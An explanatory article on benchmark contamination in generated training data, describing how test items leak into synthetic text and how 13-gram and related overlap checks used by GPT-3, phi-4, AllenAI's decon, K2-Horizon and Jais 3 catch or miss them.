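# N-gram decontamination of generated training data: the 13-gram check and what it misses

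## What is benchmark contamination, and how does it get into generated data?

Benchmark contamination occurs when a language model's training data contains questions from the tests that developers will later use to score it, or text that reveals those questions. These tests, called benchmarks, are fixed sets of questions with known answers that let developers compare models. MMLU, for instance, has thousands of multiple-choice questions from academic and professional subjects, and HumanEval has short programming problems, each with tests that the model's code must pass. A single question with its answer is a test item. To decontaminate training data, developers usually search it for runs of words, often thirteen long, that also occur in the benchmark, and delete the texts that match. Much of what they now search is text that another language model wrote, and test items can get into such text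 in ways that they can't get into ordinary web pages.

Machine learning models traditionally learn from a training set and are scored on a separate test set, held back so that the score measures performance on questions the model has not seen. The benchmark designer used to choose both sets. Now, as *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes, model developers choose their own training data, often without publishing it, while benchmark designers choose the test items and often put them online. Of the 30 models in the paper's survey, only nine had open training data or published figures on how much of the test material the training data contained.

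Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more selective set, such as questions with worked answers. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, reports that the largest model went through 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining and about 1.9 trillion more in a middle stage of better-curated text, before a final stage to improve it on chosen tasks. Test items can enter at any stage. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual ways: web crawlers pick up the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its problems; fine-tuning sets include questions modelled on it; and some developers add test items on purpose to raise their scores.

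A score on such questions overstates ability because it can come from recall. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other by seeing the answer key beforehand. Angulo and colleagues count an exposure as a leak if keeping the benchmark private would have prevented it. By that rule, a translated or partly paraphrased test item is as much a leak as a verbatim one.

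The amount that leaked test data raises a benchmark score varies a good deal. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a suite of French and English models, reports that deliberately continuing training on test data raised scores less than might be expected. The model matched the average score of a stronger competitor, Qwen-2-7B, only when benchmark data made up 16% of the training mix. Knowing that a model's training data was contaminated is therefore a reason to distrust its score, but isn't enough to correct it.

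### GPT-4 and the Codeforces problems

A well-known example dates from 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, whose training data mostly ended in September 2021. The engineer Horace He tested the model on problems from the easy category of Codeforces, a programming contest website. Codeforces publishes new problems with each round, so every problem has a date. GPT-4 solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones.

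Twenty problems is a small sample, and the newer ones might have been harder. *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compared problems published closer together. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems published before 5 September 2021 but failed on every easy problem published after 12 September, and a sudden jump in difficulty within one week is implausible. When given only a problem's title, GPT-4 replied with a link to the contest where the problem had appeared, although it had no internet access. The round number in the link was off by one.

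A later, larger study, *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023), collected Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023 and puzzles from the mathematics site Project Euler, and counted how often each appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub. After adjusting for difficulty, it found that GPT-4 did better on problems that appeared more often on GitHub, but only for problems older than its training cutoff. If the popular problems had merely been easier, one would expect the same pattern after the cutoff.

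Some later accounts get this episode wrong. Zhang and colleagues, for example, write that OpenAI had claimed state-of-the-art results on Codeforces. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) in fact gives a rating of 392, below the fifth percentile of human contestants, based on ten recent contests in which OpenAI found no contamination. He's trial showed that older problems would have produced a misleadingly high score.

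Much stronger models have since had the same problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes probing GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on that benchmark, a set of 500 software repairs drawn from public code. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original human fix or the exact wording of the task. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

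### Why developers train on generated data

Generated data, also called synthetic data, is training text that a model wrote. The model that writes it is called the generator or teacher, and the model that trains on it is called the student. For example, to make one part of the K2-Horizon training data, the team took about six million questions and retrieved eight documents for each from its own web collection. The teacher, an open model called GPT-OSS-120B, used these questions and documents to write 1.1 billion legal memoranda, lesson plans, project plans and other texts. The students, the K2-Horizon models, then trained on them.

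Developers generate training data mainly for its low cost and scale. In *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024) write that a single programming exercise from a human expert may cost dozens of US dollars, whereas generated code datasets commonly contain tens of thousands to millions of examples. Typically, the developer collects prompts, has a generator write solutions and tests, and keeps the solutions that pass. Generators can also supply text that is rare on the web, such as step-by-step planning under constraints, which is why the K2 team commissioned those documents. In all, generators produced roughly ten trillion tokens of the team's pretraining data.

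### How a test item reaches generated data

**Through the prompt.** A generator's prompt usually contains existing text, such as a web page to rephrase or a piece of code to build an exercise on. If that text is a test item or a close variant of one, the output may well be too. Test items are common in public code. Matton and colleagues searched GitHub for the HumanEval problems and found every one at least 43 times, with a median of 99. Starcoder2-Instruct, a dataset of about 238,000 generated exercises, was built from code sampled from GitHub. Test items also arrive when customers evaluate a commercial model, because they send it the benchmark's questions and the operator may later turn samples of that traffic into training data.

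Verbatim leakage looks low when the prompts are ordinary web pages. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes an audit of web text rephrased by several generators. In the worst configuration, 5,991 of about 10.5 million documents, or 0.057%, shared a run of ten words with a test item. The paper calls this negligible, which is true as a share of the corpus, but benchmarks are small. MATH-500, a popular set of mathematics problems, has 500 test items, so 5,991 documents could include each of them several times.

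A generator that was trained on a benchmark can recite its test items even when the prompt doesn't contain them. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and had them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, completed 54.6% of the questions exactly and answered 53.6% correctly from the partial text. Llama3.1-8B, from Meta, managed 3.8% and 2.4%. The Qwen model's rate of exact completion fell to zero on LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, so its MATH-500 result can't be explained by skill at guessing how mathematics questions end. A developer who asks such a model for competition-style problems may get some MATH-500 questions back.

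The generator may also reword a remembered test item, changing its names, numbers or phrasing. This is harder to document, because a reworded test item looks much like a new exercise on the same theme. Matton and colleagues found that many prompts in evol-instruct, a popular generated dataset of 110,000 programming queries, meant the same as problems in HumanEval. Adding evol-instruct to the training data of one of Cohere's models raised its HumanEval score by 9% but did not change its score on 161 newly written problems, though these were also harder, which weakens the comparison somewhat. They leave open whether the cause is leakage or chance, since there may be so few distinct short, self-contained programming exercises that a large enough dataset will cover most of them.

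Benchmark test items can get into generated data through a public dataset used as seed material. Many benchmarks include a training portion that developers may use openly; OpenAI mixed the training portions of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K, into GPT-4's training. But a collection repackaged under another name may contain the test portion too. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in a public training set for the open model Olmo 3. The Olmo team had run a decontamination pipeline and reported ZebraLogic scores; it has since corrected the error. Anyone who used that training set as seed material before the correction would have been prompting the generator with test items.

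Developers can search their prompts and seed datasets for test items before generating anything. But the generator may also recite or reword test items from its own training data. Most model developers do not publish that data, so the generator's users can usually search only its output.

### Misses and false alarms

Any check on that output makes two kinds of error. A false positive is a hit (a text the check flags) that reveals nothing about the test item, for example because the two share only a stock phrase. A false negative is a leaked test item that the check does not flag.

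Suppose a developer has 1,000 generated texts, 20 of which each leak a different test item. The check flags ten texts, of which eight are real leaks and two are false positives. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are real leaks, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Recall is the share of real leaks that the check flags, here 8 out of 20, or 40%. The developer deletes the ten flagged texts and trains the student on the remaining 990, which still include the twelve leaks the check missed.

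Precision is easy to estimate by reading the hits. Recall also depends on the total number of leaks, 20 in this example, which nobody knows in practice because counting them would require finding the ones the check missed. A low hit count is therefore equally consistent with a clean dataset and a weak check.

A low false-positive rate can also be misleading when leaks are rare. Spiesberger and colleagues used a language model to judge whether a training text and a test item posed the same problem, and compared its judgments with their own on 190 cases. The model wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that did not match. But if only 40 pairs in 1,000 matched, a 5.5% error rate on the other 960 would produce about 53 false positives, more than the 40 real matches. The researchers had a second model re-examine the pairs the first one flagged.

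### Removing text before training, marking test items after it

One way to use the results of a check is to delete matching documents before training. The K2-Horizon team deleted every document that matched a test item closely enough, 88,625 in the main count. A false positive then removes only one document out of billions, but a false negative leaves a contaminated document in the training data, which may raise the model's test score.

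The other approach keeps the training data unchanged and excludes the affected test items from the score. For GPT-4, OpenAI took three random 50-character snippets from each exam question, marked the question as contaminated if any of them appeared in the pretraining data, and recalculated the score without the marked questions. On HumanEval, where OpenAI estimated contamination at 25%, the score fell from 67.0% to 65.58%. Across the professional and academic exams, scores mostly changed little and rose about as often as they fell, so OpenAI concluded that contamination had little effect.

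That conclusion depends on the recall of the check. Leaked questions that the snippets missed, for instance because the training text had a different name or number, stay in the supposedly clean set and raise its score, which narrows the gap between the two figures. The marked questions may also differ in difficulty from the rest. OpenAI marked 39% of the questions on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and GPT-4's score rose from 161 to 167 without them, whereas removing leaked questions should lower it. Each false positive also removes a question from the test. Both writing tasks in the GRE, a graduate admission exam, were marked as contaminated, so OpenAI had no clean score to report for them.

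## How does an n-gram overlap check work?

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. An n-gram overlap check lists the n-grams of every test item and flags training texts that contain at least one of them, or some higher minimum number. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), a review of the training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, this method dominates in practice because it is simple and works on very large datasets. Comparing texts by meaning is more sensitive but takes too much computation at that scale. Developers set the method's parameters largely by rule of thumb, according to the survey, and the settings differ a good deal between recent recipes.

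### The basic procedure

Most recipes follow these steps:

1. Normalise the text. The developer puts test items and training texts into the same plain form, usually lowercase without punctuation, so that a stray comma does not prevent a match. Some recipes remove digits too, which a later section discusses.
2. Split the text into units. These may be words or tokens.
3. List every n-gram of every test item. An item of L words has L − n + 1 of them.
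4. Convert each n-gram to a hash, a number of fixed length computed from the text, and store the hashes in an index. Identical n-grams always have the same hash.
5. Move a window of n words through each training text, one word at a time, and look up the hash of each window in the index.
6. Apply a match rule to decide whether the text is a hit. The strictest rule flags a text for a single shared n-gram.
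7. Act on the hits: delete the document, cut out the matching passage, or leave the training data alone and drop the test item from the score.

The check takes little memory and computation because benchmarks are small. If 20,000 test items have 50 n-grams each, the index holds a million hashes. At eight bytes per hash, that is 8 megabytes, which fits easily in memory, and the program needs to read the training data only once. Two different n-grams can have the same hash by accident, but at this hash size that should happen only about once in 18 trillion windows of training text.

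### A worked example

This invented test item has 20 words: "A baker sells 14 loaves each morning and 9 each afternoon. How many loaves does she sell in 6 days?" It contains 20 − 13 + 1 = 8 windows of 13 words. Window 1 runs from "a baker" to "how many", and window 8 runs from "and 9" to "6 days".

A verbatim copy in the training data matches all eight. If the copy differs by one word, the result depends on where that word is:

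| Change in the training text | Windows that no longer match | Number that still match |
|---|---|---|
| "baker" becomes "grocer" (word 2) | 1 to 2 | 6 |
| "14" becomes "15" (word 4) | 1 to 4 | 4 |
| "9" becomes "8" (word 9) | 1 to 8 | 0 |
| "6" becomes "7" (word 19) | 7 to 8 | 6 |

Changing "9" to "8" hides the copy completely, because every 13-word window contains the "9". Every window also contains the rest of the eighth through thirteenth words, "and 9 each afternoon how many". If a generator swapped "afternoon" for "evening", the check would find nothing, although the problem and its answer, 138, would be the same.

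In a question of 26 words or more, no single word is in every window, so changing one word is not enough to escape the check. Escaping takes at least one change for every full 13 words, so a 40-word question needs at least three. A question of fewer than 13 words has no windows, so the developer needs a shorter n-gram or a separate rule for it.

### One match or many?

*Beyond Rephrasing* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a corpus of 686,000 textbooks that a language model wrote from retrieved source documents. The researchers removed any book that shared even one 13-gram with a test item from their benchmarks. Chinese writing has no spaces between words, so they counted each Chinese character as half a word. A 13-gram could therefore be 13 English words, 26 Chinese characters, or a mixture.

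This rule catches the baker question in three of the four edited versions above. It also produces more false positives than any other rule, especially in long texts, because every window is another chance of an accidental match. The median book in the corpus has about 44,000 tokens. Tao and colleagues therefore call their counts upper bounds on true leakage. This holds only for verbatim copying, since they acknowledge that the check would not rule out a reworded test item in a book.

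The alternative is to require a minimum share of matching n-grams, in which case the choice of denominator matters. *Infini-gram* (2024), a paper on language models built from n-gram counts, discarded a document if at least 80% of its 13-grams appeared in the evaluation set. This suited the paper's evaluation texts, which were held-out portions of the Pile, a large text collection. With short benchmark questions, the same rule would miss almost all contamination. A 1,000-word web page that quotes the baker question in full has 988 windows, of which eight, or 0.8%, match.

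A much lower threshold avoids that problem. Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025), in *MixtureVitae*, scanned a pretraining dataset of 211 billion tokens, made up of openly licensed, government and generated text. They flagged a document if it had at least three distinct matching 13-grams and a coverage of at least 0.1%, where

coverage = distinct matching 13-grams ÷ all distinct 13-grams in the document.

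Requiring three matches removes some accidental hits, but the coverage condition makes the check weaker for long documents. Twenty matching 13-grams from a test item are enough to flag a text with 5,000 distinct 13-grams (0.4%) but not a book with 40,000 (0.05%).

Nguyen and colleagues also removed stop words, very common words such as "a", "and" and "how", before forming the 13-grams. A match then has to cover thirteen substantive words, and changes to the stop words between them don't affect it. But each window also spans more of the original text. A typical stop-word list would remove eight words from the baker question ("a", "and", "how", "does", "she", "in", and "each" twice), leaving twelve, one too few for a 13-gram. With the answer appended, the item would still have only one window, and the rule requires three, so even an exact copy could not trigger the check.

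### The phi-4 algorithm

Microsoft's phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, is a useful case because generated text makes up most of its training data. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, give the algorithm they used to compare that data with 20 benchmarks. It combines a 13-gram check with a looser 7-gram check:

1. List the 13-grams of the training text. If any of them also occurs in a benchmark and is not on a list of allowed 13-grams, label the text contaminated and stop.
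2. Otherwise, list the text's 7-grams and count how many it shares with each test item.
3. For each test item, compute

   overlap ratio = shared 7-grams ÷ min(7-grams in the training text, 7-grams in the test item).

4. Take the highest ratio across all test items and compare it with two thresholds. At or above the upper threshold, the text is contaminated. Between the two, the algorithm records a partial match for information. At or below the lower threshold, the text is clean.

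Dividing by the smaller of the two n-gram counts gives a ratio of 1 whenever a web page contains a whole test item, however long the page is. The ratio is also 1 when the training text is only a fragment of a long test item.

The 7-gram stage can catch some edited copies that the 13-gram stage misses. The baker question has 20 − 7 + 1 = 14 windows of seven words. Changing "9" to "8" alters seven of them, so the overlap ratio is 7/14, or 0.5. If a generator changes all three numbers, only three windows still match and the ratio falls to 0.21. Whether the algorithm labels either copy contaminated depends on the upper threshold. A lower threshold catches more edited copies, but also flags more unrelated problems that use similar phrases.

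Abdin and colleagues show one hit in detail. In a problem from a public collection of mathematics word problems, the average weight of a boat's crew rises by 1.8 kg when a man of 71 kg replaces a man of 53 kg, and the solver must find the number of oarsmen. A test item in the benchmark AGIEval describes the same boat but states that there are ten oarsmen, and the solver must find the new man's weight. The two texts share the 13-gram "one of the crew who weighs 53 kg is replaced by a new", which is enough to label the training text contaminated. They also share fifteen 7-grams, for a ratio of 0.39.

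The hit is a real leak because the training text states the answer to the test item, 71 kg, even though the two questions differ in that each asks for a number the other supplies. A developer who set the upper threshold at 0.5 and used only 7-grams would have missed the leak.

### Exempting common phrases

Phi-4's first step uses a list of allowed 13-grams to reduce false positives. Abdin and colleagues collected 13-grams that are common in Wikipedia and in the training set, and tried not to remove texts because of them. One example is "a i only b ii only c iii only d ii and iii", which is left when a set of multiple-choice options is normalised and appears in thousands of unrelated exam questions.

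Exempting phrases by frequency can also exempt leaked test items, because an item that enough people have copied becomes a common phrase in the training set. The HumanEval problems, for example, have many copies on GitHub. If the cut-off for "common" were low enough, the check would miss the most widely leaked test items.

Nguyen and colleagues used two methods that don't depend on frequency in the training data. They wrote patterns to filter out exam instructions, formatting and other stock text. They also subtracted the 13-grams in each benchmark's own training portion from those in its test portion, so phrases that the benchmark's designers reuse from question to question no longer count. But if a test question and a training question share a reading passage, the subtraction also removes that passage from the index.

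A third possibility is to read the matches before deleting anything. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centred models adapted from K2-Horizon, describes such a review. In the main stage of training, the check matched 111,089 documents. Of these, 95,400 (86%) matched only text that did not identify any test item, such as verses of the Quran, hadith (reports of the sayings and deeds of Muhammad) and standard instructions. One such passage matched 11,485 documents. The team kept all 95,400 documents and removed the other 15,689. Without the review, it would have deleted about seven times as many, including a lot of religious text that an Arabic model has good reason to learn.

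### AllenAI's decon tool

The Jais 3 and K2-Horizon teams both used decon, an open-source program from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), a research institute that publishes its models' training data. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the institute's own models, the developers built decon for the middle stage of training because earlier research suggested that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. They removed matches with every portion of a benchmark, including its training portion, because they sometimes scored the model on questions from that portion to get a larger sample.

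Allenai's *decon* takes a reference file for each benchmark, with every test item divided into a question, an answer and, where there is one, a reading passage. It checks one window in every few of a training text, instead of looking up every window as the basic procedure does. When a window matches, the program extends the match token by token in both directions to find the full overlap, then scores it. Documents above a chosen score go into a report, which the developer can read match by match, and the program can also write a copy of the dataset without them. In a run on a 30-gigabyte web dataset, described in the documentation, *decon* searched 5.2 million lines in under four minutes and found 7,699 matches in 1,851 documents.

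Skipping windows saves time, and up to a point it loses nothing. A verbatim copy of the baker question contains eight matching windows in a row, so a program that tests every eighth window is certain to hit one of them. In general, a program that tests every m-th window cannot miss a verbatim copy of a test item of length L as long as

m ≤ L − n + 1.

Short test items therefore need a small m. The Jais 3 team calculated that with decon's default of 10, the check could miss copies of 7.61% of the indexed entries because they could fall between tested windows. The team lowered m to 3, which left no entries at risk. The guarantee covers only verbatim copies. If the baker question is changed to say "15" instead of "14", only four matching windows remain, and testing every eighth window could miss all of them.

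Rare n-grams count for more than common ones in the score. Each n-gram usually gets a weight of log(N/d), where N is the number of texts in a collection and d is the number that contain the n-gram. In a collection of 10,000 questions, a phrase that occurs in half of them has a weight of 0.7, and a phrase that occurs in only one has a weight of 9.2. This weighting partly replaces a list of allowed phrases, because a document that shares only "which of the following is" with a test item gets a low score even if the phrase isn't on a list.

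#### Settings for English and Arabic

By default, decon matches runs of five tokens and flags scores of 0.8 or more, according to *Fast contamination detection for ML training data*, the documentation of a Python version of the tool. The K2 team raised the run length to eight tokens for questions and the threshold to 0.85, and required a closer match for short test items than for long ones. Decon can use runs much shorter than thirteen words because a short match only starts the comparison. It then extends the match and flags text based on the score of the extended overlap.

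Because the n-grams are made of tokens, the same n-gram length can cover different amounts of text in different languages. The Jais 3 team found that a common OpenAI tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens) splits an Arabic word into 4.17 tokens on average, so a run of eight tokens would cover less than two words. The team used the model's own tokeniser, which needs only 1.86 tokens per word, so eight tokens cover a little over four words.

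Arabic also needs more normalisation than English. Writers often leave out the marks for short vowels, some letters have several accepted forms, and a decorative stroke can lengthen a word without changing its meaning. The same verse may therefore appear in two spellings that share no n-gram. Before matching, the Jais 3 team converted these variants to a single form in both the benchmark index and the training text.

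#### Question only, or question with answer?

A developer can index the question alone or the question with its answer. If a single match is enough to flag a text, including the answer can add hits but never removes them. Appending "138" to the baker question creates a ninth window, which matches when a training text gives the answer immediately after the question. But with multiple-choice items, many of the extra hits will be false positives, because the options are often stock phrases like the one on phi-4's list.

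If a check scores a text by the share of the test item it matches, including the answer in the test item lowers the score of a text that has only the question. The K2 team wanted this effect and scored question, answer and passage separately to get it. An example in decon's documentation shows why a lower score might be desirable. A web page reproduces a physics question about a silvered lens, followed by two wrong answer options. A model trained on that page would learn the question but not the answer.

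Generated data makes this choice riskier. A generator may copy a test question and then write its own solution, worded very differently from the benchmark's answer. The document then reveals both the question and a solution, but gets about the same overlap score as a document that contains only the question.

### Deleting documents, passages or test items

The K2-Horizon, Jais 3 and textbook teams all deleted whole documents. This removes more text when the documents are books. Tao and colleagues removed a textbook if it contained a single matching run of thirteen words, and the 579 they removed had 22.9 million tokens in total, or about 40,000 per book. That is still under 0.1% of the 32-billion-token corpus.

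Cutting out only the matching passage keeps more text than removing the whole document. OpenAI did this for GPT-3, as the next section describes. The filter behind *Infini-gram* can also delete single paragraphs, although its users chose to remove whole documents. But the cut may remove a question and leave its solution, or leave the part of the question that the generator reworded.

The source documents for generated data can also contain test items. Tao and colleagues ran their check on the pool of documents their generator worked from and flagged 12,825 records, about 0.07% of the pool's tokens. They describe this as an audit and do not report removing those records before generation, so the generator may have used some of them. A textbook section based on such a record could reword a test item so that it shares no 13-gram with the original.

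Nguyen and colleagues left the training data unchanged and removed test items, using the stricter rule that a single 13-gram match disqualifies an item. This removed 169 of the 500 problems in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and 112 of the 541 in IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit. Their model's score stayed at 0.38 on MBPP and rose from 0.19 to 0.23 on IFEval. They conclude that leakage does not explain the model's results.

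The researchers scored ten models, each trained on a different dataset, on the same reduced version of IFEval, and all ten did better than on the full test. The most likely reason is that the removed items were harder than the rest. A rise like this could hide a small benefit from leakage.

Their other test is more convincing. They trained a second model without the three parts of the dataset that accounted for 90% of the documents matching MMLU, and its MMLU accuracy was about the same. Removing whole parts also removes any reworded test items in them, which the 13-gram check would have missed.

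### How much do these checks find?

| Project | n-gram | Rule for a hit | Share of texts flagged or removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 13 words, without stop words | at least 3 matches and 0.1% coverage | 0.14% of 346 million documents |
| Tao and colleagues | 13 words, a Chinese character counting as half | any match | 0.08% of 686,000 books |
| *K2-Horizon* | 8 tokens | weighted score of 0.85 | at most 0.026% of documents in any dataset |
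| *Jais 3* | 8 tokens, with Arabic spellings folded | weighted score of 0.8, then review | 0.01% to 0.045% of lines, depending on the training stage |

All of these rates are low, but they can't be used to rank the datasets by cleanliness, because the projects used different rules and benchmarks, and a "text" may be a short conversation or a whole book. Two benchmarks can also account for most of the matches. Nguyen and colleagues found that most of the documents they flagged matched the programming benchmarks HumanEval or MBPP, and they suspect that many contain common code snippets rather than leaked test items. In the K2-Horizon data, 85% of the matches involved MMLU or its harder successor, MMLU-Pro.

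The K2 team found its highest rate, 0.026%, in instruction-style reasoning data, and the next highest, 0.017%, in the generated memoranda, plans and similar texts described in the previous section. About 172,000 of the 197,149 matches it removed were nearly exact, scoring 0.95 or higher. This could mean that edited copies are rare in the data, or that they seldom reach the 0.85 cut-off.

The benchmarks a team chooses to check matter as much as the matching rule. The K2 team scanned its data against 208 benchmarks but removed matching documents only for the 18 it reports results on. Anyone who scores the models on one of the other benchmarks can't assume its test items are absent from the training data.

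## Why thirteen words?

The number comes from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI presented in 2020. OpenAI used runs of thirteen words before training, to remove test items from the data, and again after training, to identify the test items that had stayed in. It gave a reason for the number only for the second use, which was to limit the amount of computation.

### GPT-3's training filter

Before training, OpenAI lowercased the text, removed punctuation and searched for 13-grams that also occurred in its benchmarks. It cut out each match and a window of 200 characters around it, which split the document into pieces. It discarded pieces shorter than 200 characters, and discarded the whole document if it was split into more than ten pieces.

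An earlier version of the filter deleted a document for a single match, and false positives affected long documents such as books the most. For instance, if a benchmark used a Wikipedia article that quoted one line from a novel, the filter would delete the novel.

The filter also ignored any 13-gram that occurred in more than ten training documents. OpenAI checked a sample of these and found mostly well-known cultural phrases and legal boilerplate, which it wanted the model to learn. The exemption has the same weakness as phi-4's list of allowed phrases, because it also covers any test item with copies in more than ten documents.

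A bug then made the filter fail on long documents, so much of the overlap it had detected stayed in the training data. OpenAI discovered this only after training, when retraining the model would have cost too much. It decided instead to measure the effect by marking the affected test items.

### The overlap analysis after training

For this analysis OpenAI chose a separate window length N for each benchmark:

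N = min(13, max(8, L₅)),

where L₅ is the 5th percentile of item length, meaning that about 95% of the benchmark's items have at least that many words. Nearly every item is then long enough to contain a window. The floor of 8 was there because shorter runs produced too many chance matches. OpenAI set the cap of 13 "for performance reasons", which in this context means the time and memory that the search takes. An item counted as "dirty" if even one of its N-grams occurred anywhere in the training corpus.

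N was 8 for PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, 9 for the Winograd pronoun puzzles and 10 for the quiz questions of TriviaQA. Benchmarks with longer items reached the cap of 13, which made the check more sensitive for them than the percentile rule alone. If nearly all of a benchmark's items had at least 100 words, the rule without a cap would set N at 100 or above, and one changed word in the middle of an item could prevent the check from finding a copy. Thirteen was therefore a practical compromise for long items. The procedure did not include a test of whether 13 found more leaks than 10 or 16 would have.

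The word puzzles in the test show why OpenAI wanted a minimum N. The model has to unscramble or reverse a word, and the items are so short that OpenAI set N at 2. On one anagram task, GPT-3 solved 76.2% of the dirty items and 37.4% of the clean ones. The matches were mostly palindromes and other trivial cases, such as "kayak = kayak", that the model would have found easy anyway, so the gap is weak evidence of memorisation.

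Longer windows did not prevent false positives either. DROP is a reading comprehension benchmark in which each question comes with the passage that contains its answer. With N at 13, the check marked 8,898 of its 9,536 items (93%) as dirty. GPT-3 scored 36.5 on the full benchmark and 29.5 on the clean items, again an apparent sign of leakage. OpenAI then inspected the matching training documents and found that every one contained the source passage but none of the questions or answers. The model receives the passage during the test anyway, so having seen it in training gives little advantage. OpenAI attributed the lower score to differences between the few clean items and the rest. On QuAC, a similar benchmark, only 38 of 7,353 items were clean, and GPT-3 scored higher on those (54.1) than on the full benchmark (44.3).

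Changing n would not have solved this problem, because the passages are long and appeared word for word in the training data. The remedy is to treat the passage and the question separately, as decon does. *Olmo 3* reports that decon's first version processed DROP incorrectly because the benchmark consists of short questions about a passage.

The check marked more than half the items as dirty in a quarter of the benchmarks OpenAI used, but removing those items hardly changed the score in most cases. OpenAI concluded that either the check greatly overestimated contamination or contamination had little effect.

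### How the number spread

OpenAI measured overlap with 8-grams for GPT-2 in 2019, and the longer 13-gram window caught on after GPT-3. Nguyen and colleagues call 13-grams a common size for the task and cite GPT-3 and The Pile as precedents. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) lists the measures that developers had used up to then. For two 2021 models, FLAN and GLaM, Google copied GPT-3's whole range of 8 to 13 words and its rule that one match is enough to mark an item. As with GPT-3, the results were extreme, with more than 99% of items marked on some benchmarks.

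Later recipes tend to keep the 13 and drop the range. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes the data pipeline of Marin, an open project to train language models. The pipeline deletes every document that shares an exact run of 13 words with a benchmark. This removed 13.66 billion tokens, about 0.06% of what remained after deduplication. *Tmax* (2026), a recipe for training agents that work in the command line, also uses a window of 13 and says it follows standard protocols.

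GPT-3 used a shorter window for benchmarks with short items, an adjustment that later fixed-window checks dropped. Its N of 10 for TriviaQA implies that at least 5% of the items have ten words or fewer, so a fixed 13-word check could never match them. *Tmax* also counts tokens instead of words, and since an English token averages about three-quarters of a word, its 13-token window covers roughly ten words.

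### What other developers use

Developers who don't follow GPT-3 use anything from 5 to 25 tokens, and they differ even more in what they count as a hit. Zhang and colleagues record that Alibaba, for its Qwen2 models, removed a training text if it shared at least 13 tokens with a test item, in the same order but not necessarily adjacent, and if these made up at least 60% of the shorter text. This rule can catch copies with scattered edits. If a generator changes all three numbers in the 20-word baker question, no 13-word window stays intact, but 17 words remain in order, more than the 13 required. In a long document, though, thirteen common words may appear in the right order by chance. Alibaba later went back to the simpler rule for test items, excluding any that shared a 13-gram with the training data.

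Anthropic described its decontamination procedure in the 2025 system card (the document that accompanies a model's release) for Claude Opus 4.5. For benchmarks with long items, it split the training documents and test items into runs of 20 tokens and dropped documents with more than 40% overlap. For multiple-choice benchmarks, it dropped documents that contained at least five exact question-answer pairs. Anthropic later found that rephrased questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, were still in the training data.

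More recent cards disclose less. The Claude Opus 4.6 card gives no window size and refers readers to the Opus 4.5 card. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) has no section on decontamination.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two open models from the chip maker Nvidia, uses both of the most common window lengths, 8 and 13 words. It measures overlap as the share of the benchmark question's n-grams that also appear in the training text. If that share reaches one half, a language model compares the two texts and judges whether the training text reveals the question.

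| Model or project | Year | Window | Rule for a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 2022 | 8-gram | more than 70% of the item's n-grams |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | 10 tokens or more, up to 4 mismatches | 20% or 80% of the item's tokens |
| PaLM 2 | 2023 | 15 tokens (25 for exams) | any match |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 50 characters | any of three random snippets |
| Qwen2 | 2024 | 13 tokens in order, gaps allowed | also 60% of the shorter text |
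| phi-4 | 2024 | 13-gram, then 7-gram | any match, then a minimum overlap ratio |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 20 tokens | more than 40% overlap |
| *Tmax* | 2026 | 13 tokens | any match |
| Marin | 2026 | 13 words | any match |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | 2026 | 8 and 13 words | half of the question's n-grams, then a language model's verdict |
| *K2-Horizon* | 2026 | 8 tokens | weighted score of 0.85 |

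The checks in the PaLM, PaLM 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4 rows marked test items after training, and those in the other rows were run on training data. The details for PaLM, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 come from Singh and colleagues, who give PaLM's window as 8 in their text but 13 in their summary table.

A shorter window does not always make a check more sensitive. PaLM's 8-gram check would miss an item if editing had changed a third of its 8-grams, but a single 13-word match might still catch it. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project that compares ways of building training sets, checks for MMLU questions without a fixed window, by looking for a question together with one of its answer options. According to the paper, a generally applicable rule is hard to specify because benchmarks come in so many formats and people disagree about what counts as contamination.

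### Longer or shorter?

Suppose a generator rewrites a test item and changes each word independently with probability p. A window of n words still matches only if all n words stay the same, which has a probability of

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the generator changes one word in five (p = 0.2), a 13-word window has a 5.5% chance of staying unchanged, and an 8-word window has a 17% chance.

An item usually has several windows, and under the strictest rule one survivor is enough for a hit. For an item of L words, where L is between n and 2n, the chance that at least one window survives is

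(1 − p)ⁿ × (1 + (L − n)p).

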